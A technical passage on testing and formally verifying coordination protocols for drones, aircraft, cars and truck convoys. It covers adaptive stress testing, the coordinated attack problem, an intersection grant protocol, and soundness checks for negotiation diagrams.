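Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side to look for encounters that only one of them failed. From 2,700 starts, they found 10 encounters where only ACAS X had a near-collision and 22 where only its predecessor, TCAS, did. After the second operator updates its drone's software, the tester could use the same technique to search for negotiations that worked with the old version and fail with the new one.

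### What has followed the ACAS X work

Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on several other kinds of system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied it to a commercial flight management system in development. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce the whole range of sensor errors that lead to a collision at an intersection, instead of searching only for the most likely failure.

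*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to steer two ships towards a third that is trying to avoid them. Abrupt turns reduce the optimiser's reward, which keeps the attacking ships' behaviour plausible. Over five training runs of about five days each, the best method caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of 100 scenarios. The ship under test used deliberately simple software that could react to only one other ship at a time, a weakness the researchers already knew about. The result therefore shows that the search works, but provides little evidence about the safety of real ships.

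In the same experiments, the choice of optimiser could determine whether the search found a collision. In one scenario, two of the three learning methods found none, while the third found one that involved a wider approach followed by a sharp turn. In two other scenarios, none of the three found a collision, and Sitorus and colleagues concluded that the attacking ships could not have intercepted their target.

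*DreamTest* (2026) warns that a search which starts from known failures may only repeat them, and that failures recorded during training may no longer occur in the finished system. It therefore reruns each case on the finished system and counts only new failures.

### A real platform with simulated partners

The US Department of Defense recommends "live, virtual, and constructive testing" for autonomous systems. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulators, and constructive means simulated people using simulated equipment. Testers can combine these types in one exercise.

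To test the rescue mission, the real survey drone could fly over an empty field while a computer simulated the helicopter and the other drone. The computer would send their messages over the radio and feed their positions to the survey drone's navigation software. A safety pilot would stand by to take control. The tester could then have the simulated helicopter return early without endangering a crew, and record every message, the delay before each reply, the survey drone's actual path and the battery charge it used.

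This can expose faults that a pure simulation leaves out. For instance, the drone's computer might reply late whenever it is also processing camera images, or a headwind might use up the charge the drone needed for a detour it had already accepted.

But the trials run in real time. At ten minutes each, an eight-hour day allows 48, and by the rule of three, 48 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The drone's camera cannot detect a simulated helicopter, so the tester has to insert it into the camera data, which bypasses part of the system. The test equipment can also delay messages. A half-second delay on each message would make some agreements late because of the equipment rather than the drone, so the tester needs to measure that delay first.

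Testers can also use real aircraft as partners and swap the software that controls them. In the *AT-Drone* experiments, Li and colleagues ran the partners' software on ground computers that sent commands to small drones, so a tester could change a partner's behaviour without changing the aircraft. The drones flew in a 3.6 by 5 metre area where a tracking system supplied their positions, so the flights did not test whether a drone could find the others with its own sensors.

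A set of mixed trials with no failures is evidence that the real drone can make agreements on time and keep them with its own hardware in the conditions flown. It is weaker evidence of how real partners will behave, because the partners are still simulated.

### Checking simulated partners against real ones

All three methods often rely on simulated partners, which largely reproduce their designers' assumptions. An optimiser can combine permitted behaviours in ways nobody expected, but it cannot find a failure caused by sensor noise if the simulation has none.

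Testers usually check the simulation against live trials. They use it to predict the result of a scenario, run the scenario live, and compare the reply times, terms, paths and outcomes. If these differ, they correct the simulation and check it against new live trials, because it will fit the ones used to correct it.

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS on large aircraft. The team used the data to update and validate its simulations, and found several performance problems. A later evaluation, with nine months of unscripted flights across the United States, showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes.

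Flight tests can only use encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart. Testers therefore check the simulation least in near-collisions, where they most depend on it. Tests with small drones or simulated partners can reduce this gap, but they differ from real encounters in other ways.

Physical tests can also contradict a simulation. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm designed to catch space debris. The arm appeared to meet some of its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical rig revealed hardware limitations.

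Testers can check a simulated partner's decisions in a similar way. Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether their simulated Hanabi players could predict people's moves in games not used for training, and compared how the simulated players and people gave hints. For the rescue mission, the tester could compare the simulated partner drone with logs of real exchanges. Suppose the survey drone needs a reply within eight seconds, and the logs show that one real reply in 20 takes longer. About 5% of single-reply negotiations will then miss the deadline in service, but the tester will see no late agreements if the simulated partner always replies in two seconds. The tester can then give the simulated partner the same spread of delays as the real one.

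## Reaching agreement when messages can be lost

A late reply delays the survey drone, but a lost reply also leaves it unable to determine whether its partner accepted, refused or never received the request. Confirming every message helps only partly, because the link can lose the confirmation too. No protocol can remove this uncertainty completely, but a good one controls what each party does while it lasts.

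### The coordinated attack problem

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) credit the standard version of the problem to Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). Two divisions of an army camp on hills above an enemy in a valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

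General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so A will not attack yet. General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, but B cannot tell whether it arrived, and A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A cannot tell whether that message arrived either. The problem remains even if the messenger gets through every time, because each general has to consider what would have happened if the last trip had failed.

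More acknowledgements don't help, but perhaps a cleverer protocol would. Suppose one guaranteed that whenever one general attacks, the other does too. Consider any case in which they attack, and suppose the enemy had instead captured the last messenger to arrive before the attack and every later one. The sender of that last message would see the same events, since nothing reached the sender afterwards in the original case either, and so would still attack. By the protocol's guarantee, the other general must then attack too, even without the last message.

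By the same reasoning, we can remove the message before it, and then the one before that, until both generals attack although no message has arrived. But they had no plan to attack without one, so no such protocol can exist, however many messages it uses.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of what the generals would need to know. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that under any correct protocol, the attack would have to be common knowledge when it happened. After the first message is delivered, B knows that A wants to attack, and after the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows. Each delivered message adds at most one such level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the attack common knowledge.

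The extra levels can change what people do, as the muddy children puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because her own forehead might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. The father asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so when the father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately that at least one of them was muddy, neither could have worked it out. A radio message that may not arrive is more like the private message than the public announcement.

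Halpern and Moses proved that when a link may lose any message, exchanging messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without them. A shared clock is one way around this, because at five o'clock everyone with access to the clock has common knowledge of the time. The rescue teams could therefore agree before the mission that the helicopter has the corridor for the first half of every hour and the drone has it for the second, with a gap to allow for clock error. This schedule needs no messages during the mission, but the drone must wait for its turn even when the corridor is empty.

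Reliable delivery does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or one second later, and has no timestamp. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so it must wait longer to be sure that the sender knows. Each further level of knowledge about what the other party knows takes longer still, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If the parties share a clock and the message includes its sending time, both can treat the message as common knowledge one second after that time. Engineers can often provide a shared clock, but they can rarely guarantee delivery over a radio link.

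### What the result rules out

Over a link that may lose any message, no protocol can guarantee that two parties will commit to a joint action together if neither would take that action without hearing from the other. Halpern and Moses also proved that, even if the parties may act at different times, no protocol can guarantee that if one acts, the other eventually will.

A and B can act together with high probability. Suppose A sends ten messengers and attacks regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that A attacks alone is one in 10 billion. This figure depends on the losses being independent, and a hill between two radios would block all ten copies of a message. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone, 2014) cites a theorem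 that any procedure with *r* rounds of messages has at least a 1/(*r* + 1) chance of disagreement, which is about 9% for ten rounds. The theorem concerns the worst pattern of losses, such as one a jammer might choose, so it is consistent with the much smaller figure for random losses.

Engineers can also choose a task that needs less agreement. The generals are in trouble if either acts alone, but a helicopter can safely stay out of a corridor even if the drone never crosses, losing only some time. The helicopter can therefore commit to staying out first, and the drone can enter only after it receives the helicopter's permission. If the drone's request is lost, nothing changes, and if the permission is lost, the helicopter waits unnecessarily. The drone needs confirmation that the helicopter is staying out, but the helicopter doesn't need confirmation that the drone received its permission.

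This works because waiting is a safe default. It would not help two aircraft seconds from colliding, because doing nothing would be dangerous. It also does not specify how the helicopter learns that it can stop waiting.

### Requests and grants at an intersection

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) presents a protocol of this kind for self-driving cars at an intersection. Traffic rules set the initial priorities. For example, a car turning left must give way to an oncoming car going straight. To turn first, it requests a temporary rise in priority.

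1. An online service regularly gives each car a list of the higher-priority cars that could reach the intersection in time to conflict with its turn. If the list is out of date, or a car on it is out of radio range, the car may not make a request.
2. The car sends a request to every car on the list.
3. Each of those cars predicts when it and the requester will be in the intersection, and adds a safety margin. It refuses if the two periods overlap or if it has already granted priority to a different car. If it has a request of its own open, the older request wins.
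4. The requester may enter only when every relevant car has granted the request. After a refusal or a missing reply, it cancels the request and tries again.
5. The cars that granted the request stay out until the requester has left.

A car never grants a request if it expects to have to slow down, and it cannot make a counter-proposal. The grant mainly protects the requesting car if it gets stuck halfway through its turn, because the oncoming car has already agreed to wait.

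### Why a grant should not expire on a timer

In an earlier version of the protocol, a grant lasted for a fixed time, so a lost message could not block the intersection forever. But suppose a grant lasts eight seconds and, after four, the turning car stops for a pedestrian. When the grant expires, the protocol lets another car enter while the first is still in the intersection. Both cars have followed the rules, and only a separate safety system, such as automatic braking, can prevent a collision. A longer timer makes this less likely, but it also makes everyone wait longer after an ordinary turn.

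Casimiro and colleagues replaced the timer with a release message, which the turning car sends after leaving the intersection. A car that stops inside therefore stays protected until it leaves. However, if the release message is lost, the other cars could wait forever. The protocol therefore also checks the turning car's reported position against a map, and ends the grant when the car is outside the intersection and moving away. Cameras or laser sensors could also detect that the car has left.

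| How the grant ends | If the car stops inside | If the release message gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Others may enter too soon | Not applicable |
| Release message only | Others wait | Others wait forever |
| Release message or observed departure | Others wait | Others go once they observe the departure |

Observation can also fail, because if the position reports travel over the same radio as the release message, one fault can stop both. The other cars then have to wait until contact returns or their own sensors show a clear road. A wrong report is more dangerous than a missing one, because it can end the grant while the back of the car is still in the way. A car that breaks down inside the intersection will block it indefinitely. Casimiro and colleagues suggest a recovery procedure that makes sure the road is clear before it cancels the grant.

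In the rescue mission, a timer can safely limit when the drone may enter the corridor, but not how long the helicopter must stay out. A drone that has not entered by 10:05 has to ask again. If it entered at 10:04 and is still inside at 10:06, the helicopter waits until it can confirm that the drone has left.

Short permissions also help the coordinator, whose order to revoke a crossing may get lost. If the drone may enter only while it receives renewals every few seconds, the coordinator can revoke permission by no longer sending them, and a broken link has the same effect. A drone that loses permission once inside should leave by a safe route, since stopping would block the corridor.

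Even without the timer, cars can get stuck in another way. Suppose two cars make requests at about the same time, and both need permission from the same two other cars. Each of those other cars can grant only one request, and the requests may reach them in different orders. Each requester could then receive one grant and one refusal, cancel, and try again with the same result. Casimiro and colleagues suggest making the car with the newer request back off long enough for the older request to succeed. Their proof of progress assumes that messages arrive on time and that openings in the traffic keep occurring, so it does not establish soundness, the property that a negotiation can be completed from every state it can reach.

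### Testing the protocol in simulation

Casimiro and colleagues simulated two cars approaching an intersection from opposite directions, with one intending to turn left across the other's path. The turning car always started 65 metres from the centre and made its request at 30 metres. The oncoming car started at one of 29 distances, from 13 to 125 metres, which varied the gap between their arrivals. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

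Researchers compared the protocol with a risk estimator, which uses each car's position and speed to judge whether it is about to go when it should stop. The estimator triggers an emergency stop if the estimated risk exceeds 75%. They tested the estimator alone, the protocol alone and both together.

Some tests added sensor noise at 1.5 or 2 times the normal level. In others, the turning car lost all communication for one, two or three seconds, starting at 51, 31 or 11 metres from the centre. In the offender test, the turning car sent the usual messages but ignored priorities and emergency stops.

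The table shows the number of starting distances, out of 29, at which at least one run had a collision or a dangerous situation. A collision means both cars were in the shared part of their paths at once, and a dangerous situation means their fronts came within four metres of each other. Rows N0 and N1 probably show the two noise levels, although the original labels are inconsistent.

| Condition | Collisions: estimator | Collisions: protocol | Collisions: both | Dangerous: estimator | Dangerous: protocol | Dangerous: both |
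|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise (N0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise (N1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Offender | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Silent from 51 m, 1 s | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent from 51 m, 2 s | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent from 51 m, 3 s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent from 31 m, 1 s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent from 31 m, 2 s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
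| Silent from 31 m, 3 s | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Silent from 11 m, 1 s | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Silent from 11 m, 2 s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent from 11 m, 3 s | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding the offender, the estimator alone had collisions in 45 of 348 combinations of condition and starting distance, the protocol alone had none, and the two together had one. Adding the estimator to the protocol reduced the dangerous combinations from nine to one. With normal or increased noise, the protocol delayed the oncoming car by less than a tenth of a second, except when the car started so close to the intersection that delays in starting the simulation held it up.

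The protocol protects much less well against a car that enters without permission. In the offender test, one collision occurred with the protocol alone, two with the estimator alone, and two with both. These numbers are too small to rank the three setups.

The estimator was also a fairly weak baseline. Used alone, the oncoming car's estimator detected every dangerous situation, but often too late for the car to stop. In normal conditions, half of the emergency stops it triggered were false alarms. Its runs had fewer collisions at the higher noise level than in normal conditions, which suggests that chance or the simulator affected some of the counts.

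The protocol had no collisions in 290 runs under normal conditions. By the rule of three, that would put the collision rate below about 1%, if the runs were independent and the starting distances matched those in real traffic. The tests used only two cars, so they could not produce the deadlock that needs two requesters and two other cars. Messages arrived instantly unless the researchers cut the link, whereas real networks delay some messages and lose others at random.

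### An unexpected collision

Casimiro and colleagues did not expect the collision that happened when the turning car went silent for three seconds from 11 metres, and they could not say whether the safety systems had failed or the simulation contained an error. Their correctness proof covers less than the word "correctness" suggests, so the collision does not necessarily contradict it.

They proved that cars running the protocol follow its rules for making, answering and releasing requests, even when messages are lost. In particular, no car enters without all the grants it needs. They assumed that a car with all its grants can cross safely if it starts at once, and that a car which takes too long keeps reporting its position to the others. A car that falls silent just before entering may break the second assumption, in which case the proof no longer applies.

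The emergency stop is another possible cause of the collision. It overrides the protocol, and the proof does not model how it moves or stops a car. At the starting distance where the collision happened, the turning car's emergency stop triggered and the oncoming car's did not. The turning car may have stopped in the oncoming car's path, but the published results do not give the sequence of events. The protocol alone had no collision in the same conditions, but a difference of one collision is weak evidence that combining it with the emergency stop was the cause.

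The program may also differ from the algorithm in the proof. In the paper's description, for example, the function that checks a request returns "true" when the two cars' predicted times in the intersection do not overlap, but in the printed pseudocode it returns "true" when they do. This is probably a slip in the printed version, because the simulated cars did refuse requests when the gap was too small. But the proof would not have revealed the mistake, since it assumes that a "true" result means a safe crossing.

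An engineer who sees such a collision should try to reproduce it with the same random settings, then check each assumption of the proof against the logs. If an assumption failed, the proof may still be valid, but the system needs protection for when that assumption does not hold. If the program did not follow the algorithm, it needs fixing. If neither happened and the simulator was working, there is a mistake in the proof. Until someone finds the cause, the proof is not a good reason to dismiss the collision as a simulator error.

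### Limiting how long vehicles disagree

The intersection protocol lets one party wait while it is in doubt. Vehicles in a close convoy cannot wait, because they need compatible settings at every moment. For example, they may all have to limit their acceleration and braking to suit the vehicle with the weakest brakes. If one vehicle misses a change to that limit, it may follow the others too closely.

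Morales-Ponce and colleagues designed a protocol that allows such disagreements but limits each one to a single round of messages. In every round, each vehicle sends its information to all the others. A vehicle that receives everything uses a fixed formula to choose the setting for the next round, so vehicles with the same information choose the same setting. If a vehicle misses anything, it uses a safe default in the next round and sends a default marker instead of its usual information.

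Suppose three trucks are travelling together, and in round 1 the third truck misses a message from the first. In round 2, the round of disagreement, the third truck uses the default while the other two still use the cooperative setting. The third truck also sends its default marker in that round. Each of the other trucks either receives the marker or detects that a message is missing, and in either case it uses the default in round 3. If every message arrives in rounds 2 and 3, all three return to a cooperative setting in round 4.

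This does not contradict the coordinated attack result, because the protocol does not guarantee that the trucks will agree in the round after a loss. It treats a missing message as a warning, so the disagreement lasts at most one round, although a later loss can start a new one.

The guarantee assumes that the vehicles know who is in the group and share an accurate clock, for instance through GPS. It also assumes that every message arrives within a known time limit or not at all, and that each round is slightly longer than that limit. Morales-Ponce and colleagues suggest that the limit could be 100 milliseconds or less. A truck moving at 30 metres per second travels about three metres in a round of about that length.

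Shorter rounds reduce the risk of an accident because each disagreement ends sooner. But more messages miss the deadline, so the vehicles cooperate less and spend more time in the slower default mode.

The convoy's default could be ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance using each truck's own sensors. The trucks can all switch to it within a fraction of a second, but they need several seconds to open the larger gaps it requires. Their cooperative spacing must therefore be safe throughout that transition, including the round in which one truck has switched and the others have not.

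## Proving that a negotiation can always finish

A negotiation can get stuck even when every message arrives, for example if the rules leave the helicopter waiting for a request that the drone will never send. Tests can miss this kind of fault when it depends on an unusual reply. But a protocol is a finite set of rules, so a program can often check every course the negotiation could take under them.

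### Negotiation diagrams

*On Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive* (Esparza and Desel, 2013) represents a negotiation as a diagram of small joint decisions, called atomic negotiations, or steps for short. Each step has a fixed set of parties, who meet and choose one of several results. For each party and result, a next-step function gives the step or steps that the party is ready for next. Every party to the negotiation takes part in the first and last steps.

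In one example, a teenage daughter asks her father whether she can go to a party. The possible results are "yes", "no" and "ask mother". After "ask mother", the daughter is ready for a step with her mother. The mother cannot tell in advance whether her daughter will come to her, so from the start she is ready either for that step or for the end of the negotiation.

A configuration lists what each party is ready for at one moment. A step can happen when all its parties are ready for it. Those parties choose a result, and the next-step function updates what each of them is ready for. What the other parties are ready for does not change. A deadlock is a configuration in which no step can happen before the negotiation has ended.

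In these terms, a negotiation is sound if it can still finish from every configuration it can reach. This rules out deadlocks as well as livelocks, in which the parties can keep acting but can no longer finish. Esparza and Desel also required every step to be possible in at least one run, but *Soundness in Negotiations* (Esparza, Kuperberg and colleagues, 2018) dropped this condition to get simpler results.

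### A deadlock over the corridor

A small diagram of the search-and-rescue mission might have three parties and five steps. All three parties take part in Start and End. In Clearance, the drone asks the coordinator to approve the crossing. In Slot, the drone and the helicopter agree on a time. In Release, the drone tells the helicopter that it has left the corridor. The diagram leaves out the other drone and the coordinator's right to revoke permission later.

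| Step | Result | Drone's next step | Helicopter's next step | Coordinator's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Begin | Clearance | Slot | Clearance |
| Clearance | Approve | Slot | Not involved | End |
| Clearance | Veto | End | Not involved | End |
| Slot | Grant | Release | Release | Not involved |
| Slot | Refuse | End | End | Not involved |
| Release | Clear | End | End | Not involved |

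This negotiation works whenever the coordinator approves. After a veto, the drone and the coordinator are ready for End, but the helicopter is still ready only for Slot. End requires the helicopter and Slot requires the drone, so neither step can happen and the negotiation never finishes. A tester would miss this problem if the coordinator approved every crossing, but the diagram has only six reachable configurations, so anyone who lists them all will find it.

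One repair is to make the helicopter ready for either Slot or End after Start, as the mother is in the family example. All three parties can then go to End after a veto. After an approval, End cannot happen too early, because the drone is not ready for it.

Another repair is to include the helicopter in Clearance, so that it learns the coordinator's decision at the same time as the drone. An approval sends the drone and the helicopter to Slot, and a veto sends everyone to End. Both repairs make the negotiation sound, but the choice affects how easily engineers can check a larger version.

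### What it costs to check

The general method is to model-check every reachable configuration, but this has the same state explosion problem as testing. If each party can be at any of five steps independently of the others, ten parties have 5¹⁰ configurations, or about 9.8 million, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

Checking soundness is PSPACE-complete for diagrams in general. This means that the check needs only an amount of memory polynomial in the diagram's size, but is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, so adding a few parties can greatly increase the running time.

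The check is far easier if the diagram is deterministic, meaning that each party has exactly one next step after each result. Esparza and colleagues proved that the check is then NLOGSPACE-complete, about as hard as finding out whether a route connects two points on a map. A computer can do this in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the diagram multiplies the time by at most a roughly fixed factor.

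| Kind of diagram | Difficulty of checking soundness |
|---|---|
| Any | PSPACE-complete |
| No loops | coNP-complete (probably exponential in the worst case) |
| No loops, and at least one deterministic party in every step | Polynomial time |
| All parties deterministic, loops allowed | NLOGSPACE-complete, so also polynomial time |

Determinism helps because a program can search the diagram itself instead of listing configurations. In a sound diagram, a party with only one next step must eventually take it, because it has no other way to reach the end. Esparza and colleagues used this to show that every route through a sound deterministic diagram corresponds to something that can really happen. They then proved that a deterministic diagram is unsound exactly when it contains at least one of these patterns:

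- A dead end, where a party can arrive at a step from which none of its routes leads to the end.
- A fork, where two parties leave a shared step by separate routes, and each arrives at a step that needs the other.
- A loop in which no single step includes all the parties that take part in the loop.

The corridor deadlock is a fork. The drone and the helicopter leave Start by separate routes, and after a veto the drone is stuck at End waiting for the helicopter, while the helicopter is stuck at Slot waiting for the drone. Finding this pattern is more useful to an engineer than just learning that the negotiation is "unsound", because it shows which steps to change.

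### Shrinking a diagram to a single step

Another way to check a deterministic diagram is to simplify it. *On Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive II* (Esparza and Desel, 2014) uses three rules to do this. The merge rule combines two results of a step if they send every party to the same place. The shortcut rule joins two steps if a result of one always makes the other possible without waiting for anyone else. The iteration rule removes a result that only sends everyone back to the same step. These rules can reduce a diagram to a single step if and only if it is sound.

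In the version where the helicopter attends Clearance, a grant in Slot always leads straight to Release, so the shortcut rule joins the two. Both results of Slot now send the drone and the helicopter to End, and the merge rule combines those results. The shortcut rule then absorbs Slot into Clearance, and the merge rule combines "approve" with "veto", since both now send everyone to End. Two more shortcuts join Start, Clearance and End into one step, which proves that the negotiation is sound.

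In the faulty version, the rules simplify the approval route in much the same way. No rule applies to the veto route, which still leaves the helicopter at Slot and the others at End, so this faulty route is the part of the diagram that remains.

While preparing a journal version, Esparza and Desel found that a lemma in their 2014 paper was false. The three rules were correct, but the published procedure for choosing which rule to apply next was not. *Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive* (2016) contains a corrected procedure that still takes polynomial time. An engineer who had programmed the original procedure would have needed to replace it, even though the main theorems still held.

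### Restricting the protocol as a design choice

Either repair is easy to check in the five-step corridor diagram. Suppose the designers then allow counter-proposals by adding a result to Slot that sends the drone and the helicopter back to Slot. If the helicopter attends Clearance, the diagram is still deterministic, and the check takes polynomial time in the size of the protocol. If the helicopter instead waits for either Slot or End, the diagram has both a loop and a party with a choice of next steps, so it no longer belongs to any of the classes for which Esparza and colleagues guarantee a polynomial-time check.

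Designers can therefore decide how hard their protocol will be to verify. A protocol that is easier to verify is less flexible and needs more communication. The helicopter crew, for example, has to take part in every clearance, including those that end in a veto. If three drones might approach a helicopter in any order, the helicopter would naturally be ready for three different steps, so a deterministic protocol would need to fix the order or bring all the drones into one step.

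Business software gives some idea of how often people can accept such limits. According to Esparza and colleagues, about 70% of the industrial workflows in several published collections have the equivalent of the deterministic form, and about 60% also have no loops. Protocols for moving vehicles may need more choices than these office procedures do.

The restriction also helps with other checks. Suppose the drone reserves the corridor in a shared record when it gets a grant and cancels the reservation at Release. If a programmer adds an "abort" result that goes to End without cancelling the reservation, the negotiation is still sound, but the corridor stays reserved after everyone has finished. Esparza and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding this type of error in sound deterministic diagrams without loops. *Negotiation Games* (2015) shows that polynomial time is also enough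 to determine whether some of the parties can force a particular outcome in a sound deterministic diagram.

### An auction that never settles

Engineers use other modelling languages when the outcome depends on data such as prices. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) models an auction with no auctioneer, which other researchers had proposed for dividing locations among a fleet of drones. Each drone bids for the tasks it wants and sends its bids to its neighbours. A drone that learns of a higher bid records the bid and who made it. The auction succeeds when all the drones have the same record, with one winner for each task.

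Alloy is a modelling language with an analyser that turns a model into a logical formula and searches for a counterexample to a stated property, up to a model size set by the user. Even with only three bidders and two items, the rules for resolving conflicting bids in Mirzaei and Esposito's model produced more than 259,000 logical clauses, and the check took about a day. They replaced Alloy's built-in integers and three-way relations with simpler structures, which reduced the formula to about 190,000 clauses and the time to less than two hours.

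The property was that all bidders agree after a fixed number of messages, equal to the number of items multiplied by the greatest number of hops between any two bidders. The highest bid for each item only has to cross the network once. This property is stronger than soundness, which requires that agreement remain possible but doesn't limit how long it takes.

The auction failed when the bidders combined two policies that each seem reasonable. Under the release policy, a drone that loses a task withdraws its bids for the tasks it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids assuming it would have the lost task. Under the other policy, a drone may bid more for a task because of the tasks it already holds. For example, a drone already flying to one search area might bid more for the area next door.

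Suppose drone 1 bids 10 for area A and then 20 for area C, while drone 2 bids 10 for C and then 20 for A. When they exchange bids, each has been outbid on its first choice, so it also releases its second. Neither drone then holds an area, and they repeat the same bids forever. If each drone instead bids 20 for its first choice and 10 for its second, drone 1 wins A, drone 2 wins C, and the auction ends.

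Mirzaei and Esposito attribute the failure to bids that rise as a bidder collects items, both in their explanation and in the caption of their example. The one sentence where they attribute it to the opposite kind of bidding is therefore probably a slip.

They also removed the rule that bidders may not bid again on an item once outbid. As they expected, the analyser found cases in which the bidders never agreed. A faulty or malicious drone, perhaps from a second operator, could therefore block the whole auction by continuing to bid.

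A counterexample with two drones is enough to show that the combination of policies is unsafe to rely on. Mirzaei and Esposito found no failure with the other combinations they checked, but this is weaker evidence because Alloy would have missed any failure that needs more bidders or items than the limit allowed.

### Merging maps between robots

A more elaborate exchange comes from a 2019 programming contest in which teams of software agents had to assemble structures in a simulated world. Each agent starts with its own map, with its starting point at (0, 0), and agents merge their maps when they meet. Luckcuck and Cardoso (2021) examined the winning team's map-merging protocol after the contest in *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest*. The team had many failures during its matches, most of them still unexplained.

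Every map has a leader, which is at first the agent that made it. To merge two maps:

1. An agent asks its leader to merge with an agent it has met.
2. The leader asks the other agent who its leader is.
3. If the other leader has a lower number, the request ends there, because the lower number has priority.
4. Otherwise, the requesting leader asks the other leader to confirm. The other leader cancels if it has meanwhile lost control of its map in a different merge.
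5. If the other leader confirms, the requesting leader takes over both maps and informs all the agents involved.

Step 4 deals with a fault that would be easy to miss in testing. Agent 2 may ask agent 3 who its leader is just before agent 3 hands its map to agent 1, so the answer is out of date by the time agent 2 tries to merge.

Luckcuck and Cardoso described the protocol in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages, and checked it with the model checker FDR. One person wrote the description by hand, part-time over about 12 months, from the team's code and an account in English. It is only about 440 lines long, but with three agents it has 1,597,190 states and 6,334,936 transitions between them.

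FDR confirmed that the model could reproduce six scenarios based on the team's matches, including the one with the outdated answer. Each check took about a second. Exhaustive checks, which took up to nine seconds each, found no endless internal activity and no point at which the same history could lead to different behaviour. Another check tested whether one leader ends up in charge of all three agents.

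Luckcuck and Cardoso conclude that the maps eventually merge without a deadlock. But by their own definition of the comparison that FDR makes, the formula they print shows only that the model can reach a full merge, not that it always will. Soundness would also require a full merge to remain possible from every state the model can reach. The two sides of the formula may simply be reversed in the paper, and anyone relying on the proof should rerun the check.

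The proof also assumes that every agent eventually replies. It leaves out the contents of the maps, so it would not reveal an error in converting coordinates.

Luckcuck and Cardoso ran into state explosion when they added a fourth agent. The scenario checks went from about one second to about 98 on average, and the exhaustive checks used up all 8 GB of the computer's memory. They had not designed the model for four agents, so a more efficient version might scale better.

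### Unsafe terms, missed deadlines and lost messages

The corridor negotiation would still be sound if Slot assigned the drone and the helicopter the same minute. Soundness concerns only whether the parties can reach the end, and the diagram contains no positions, speeds or battery levels. Engineers have to check separately that the terms satisfy the mission constraints.

Even a sound negotiation may never end. Esparza and Desel give the example of a father and mother who keep sending their daughter back to each other. She can give up after any round, so the negotiation can always end, but nothing forces her to give up. Similarly, the drone and the helicopter could exchange counter-proposals until the drone's battery runs low. A designer can prevent this by replacing the loop with three copies of Slot, the last of which allows only a grant or a refusal. This limits the number of rounds, but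 not how long each one takes.

Adding time to the diagram can make it much harder to check. *A local-time semantics for negotiations* (Mukund, Roy and Srivathsan, 2023) gives each party its own clocks, which can run at different speeds, and lets designers require the parties' clocks to agree at chosen steps. Checking whether a given result can ever happen is PSPACE-complete if all the steps require agreement between clocks, or if none do. If only some do, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every such diagram. A mission could easily have this mixture, for instance if the aircraft synchronise their clocks at Start and then rely on their own timers.

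The diagram also represents each step as a single event. *Active Learning for Sound Negotiations* (2021) uses a definition in which the parties choose a common result once they are all at a step. No protocol can guarantee this over a link that can lose messages, as the coordinated attack problem shows. The helicopter may grant the slot and move on to Release while the drone, having received nothing, is still at Slot. No configuration in the corridor diagram represents that situation, so a proof about the diagram does not cover it.

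Engineers can draw sending, receiving and losing a message as separate steps, but a drone that has sent a request must then be ready for either a reply or a timeout. If the drone takes the timeout step alone, that step has no deterministic party, and the diagram is no longer guaranteed to be checkable in polynomial time. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a realistic model of the link and one that is easy to check at scale. With two or three parties, the realistic model will often still be small enough to check exhaustively.

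### Any number of parties

A proof for three parties does not automatically hold for four, just as tests of ACAS X with two aircraft could not reveal its failures with three. Checking one number of parties after another never covers every possible number, and state explosion soon makes the next check infeasible.

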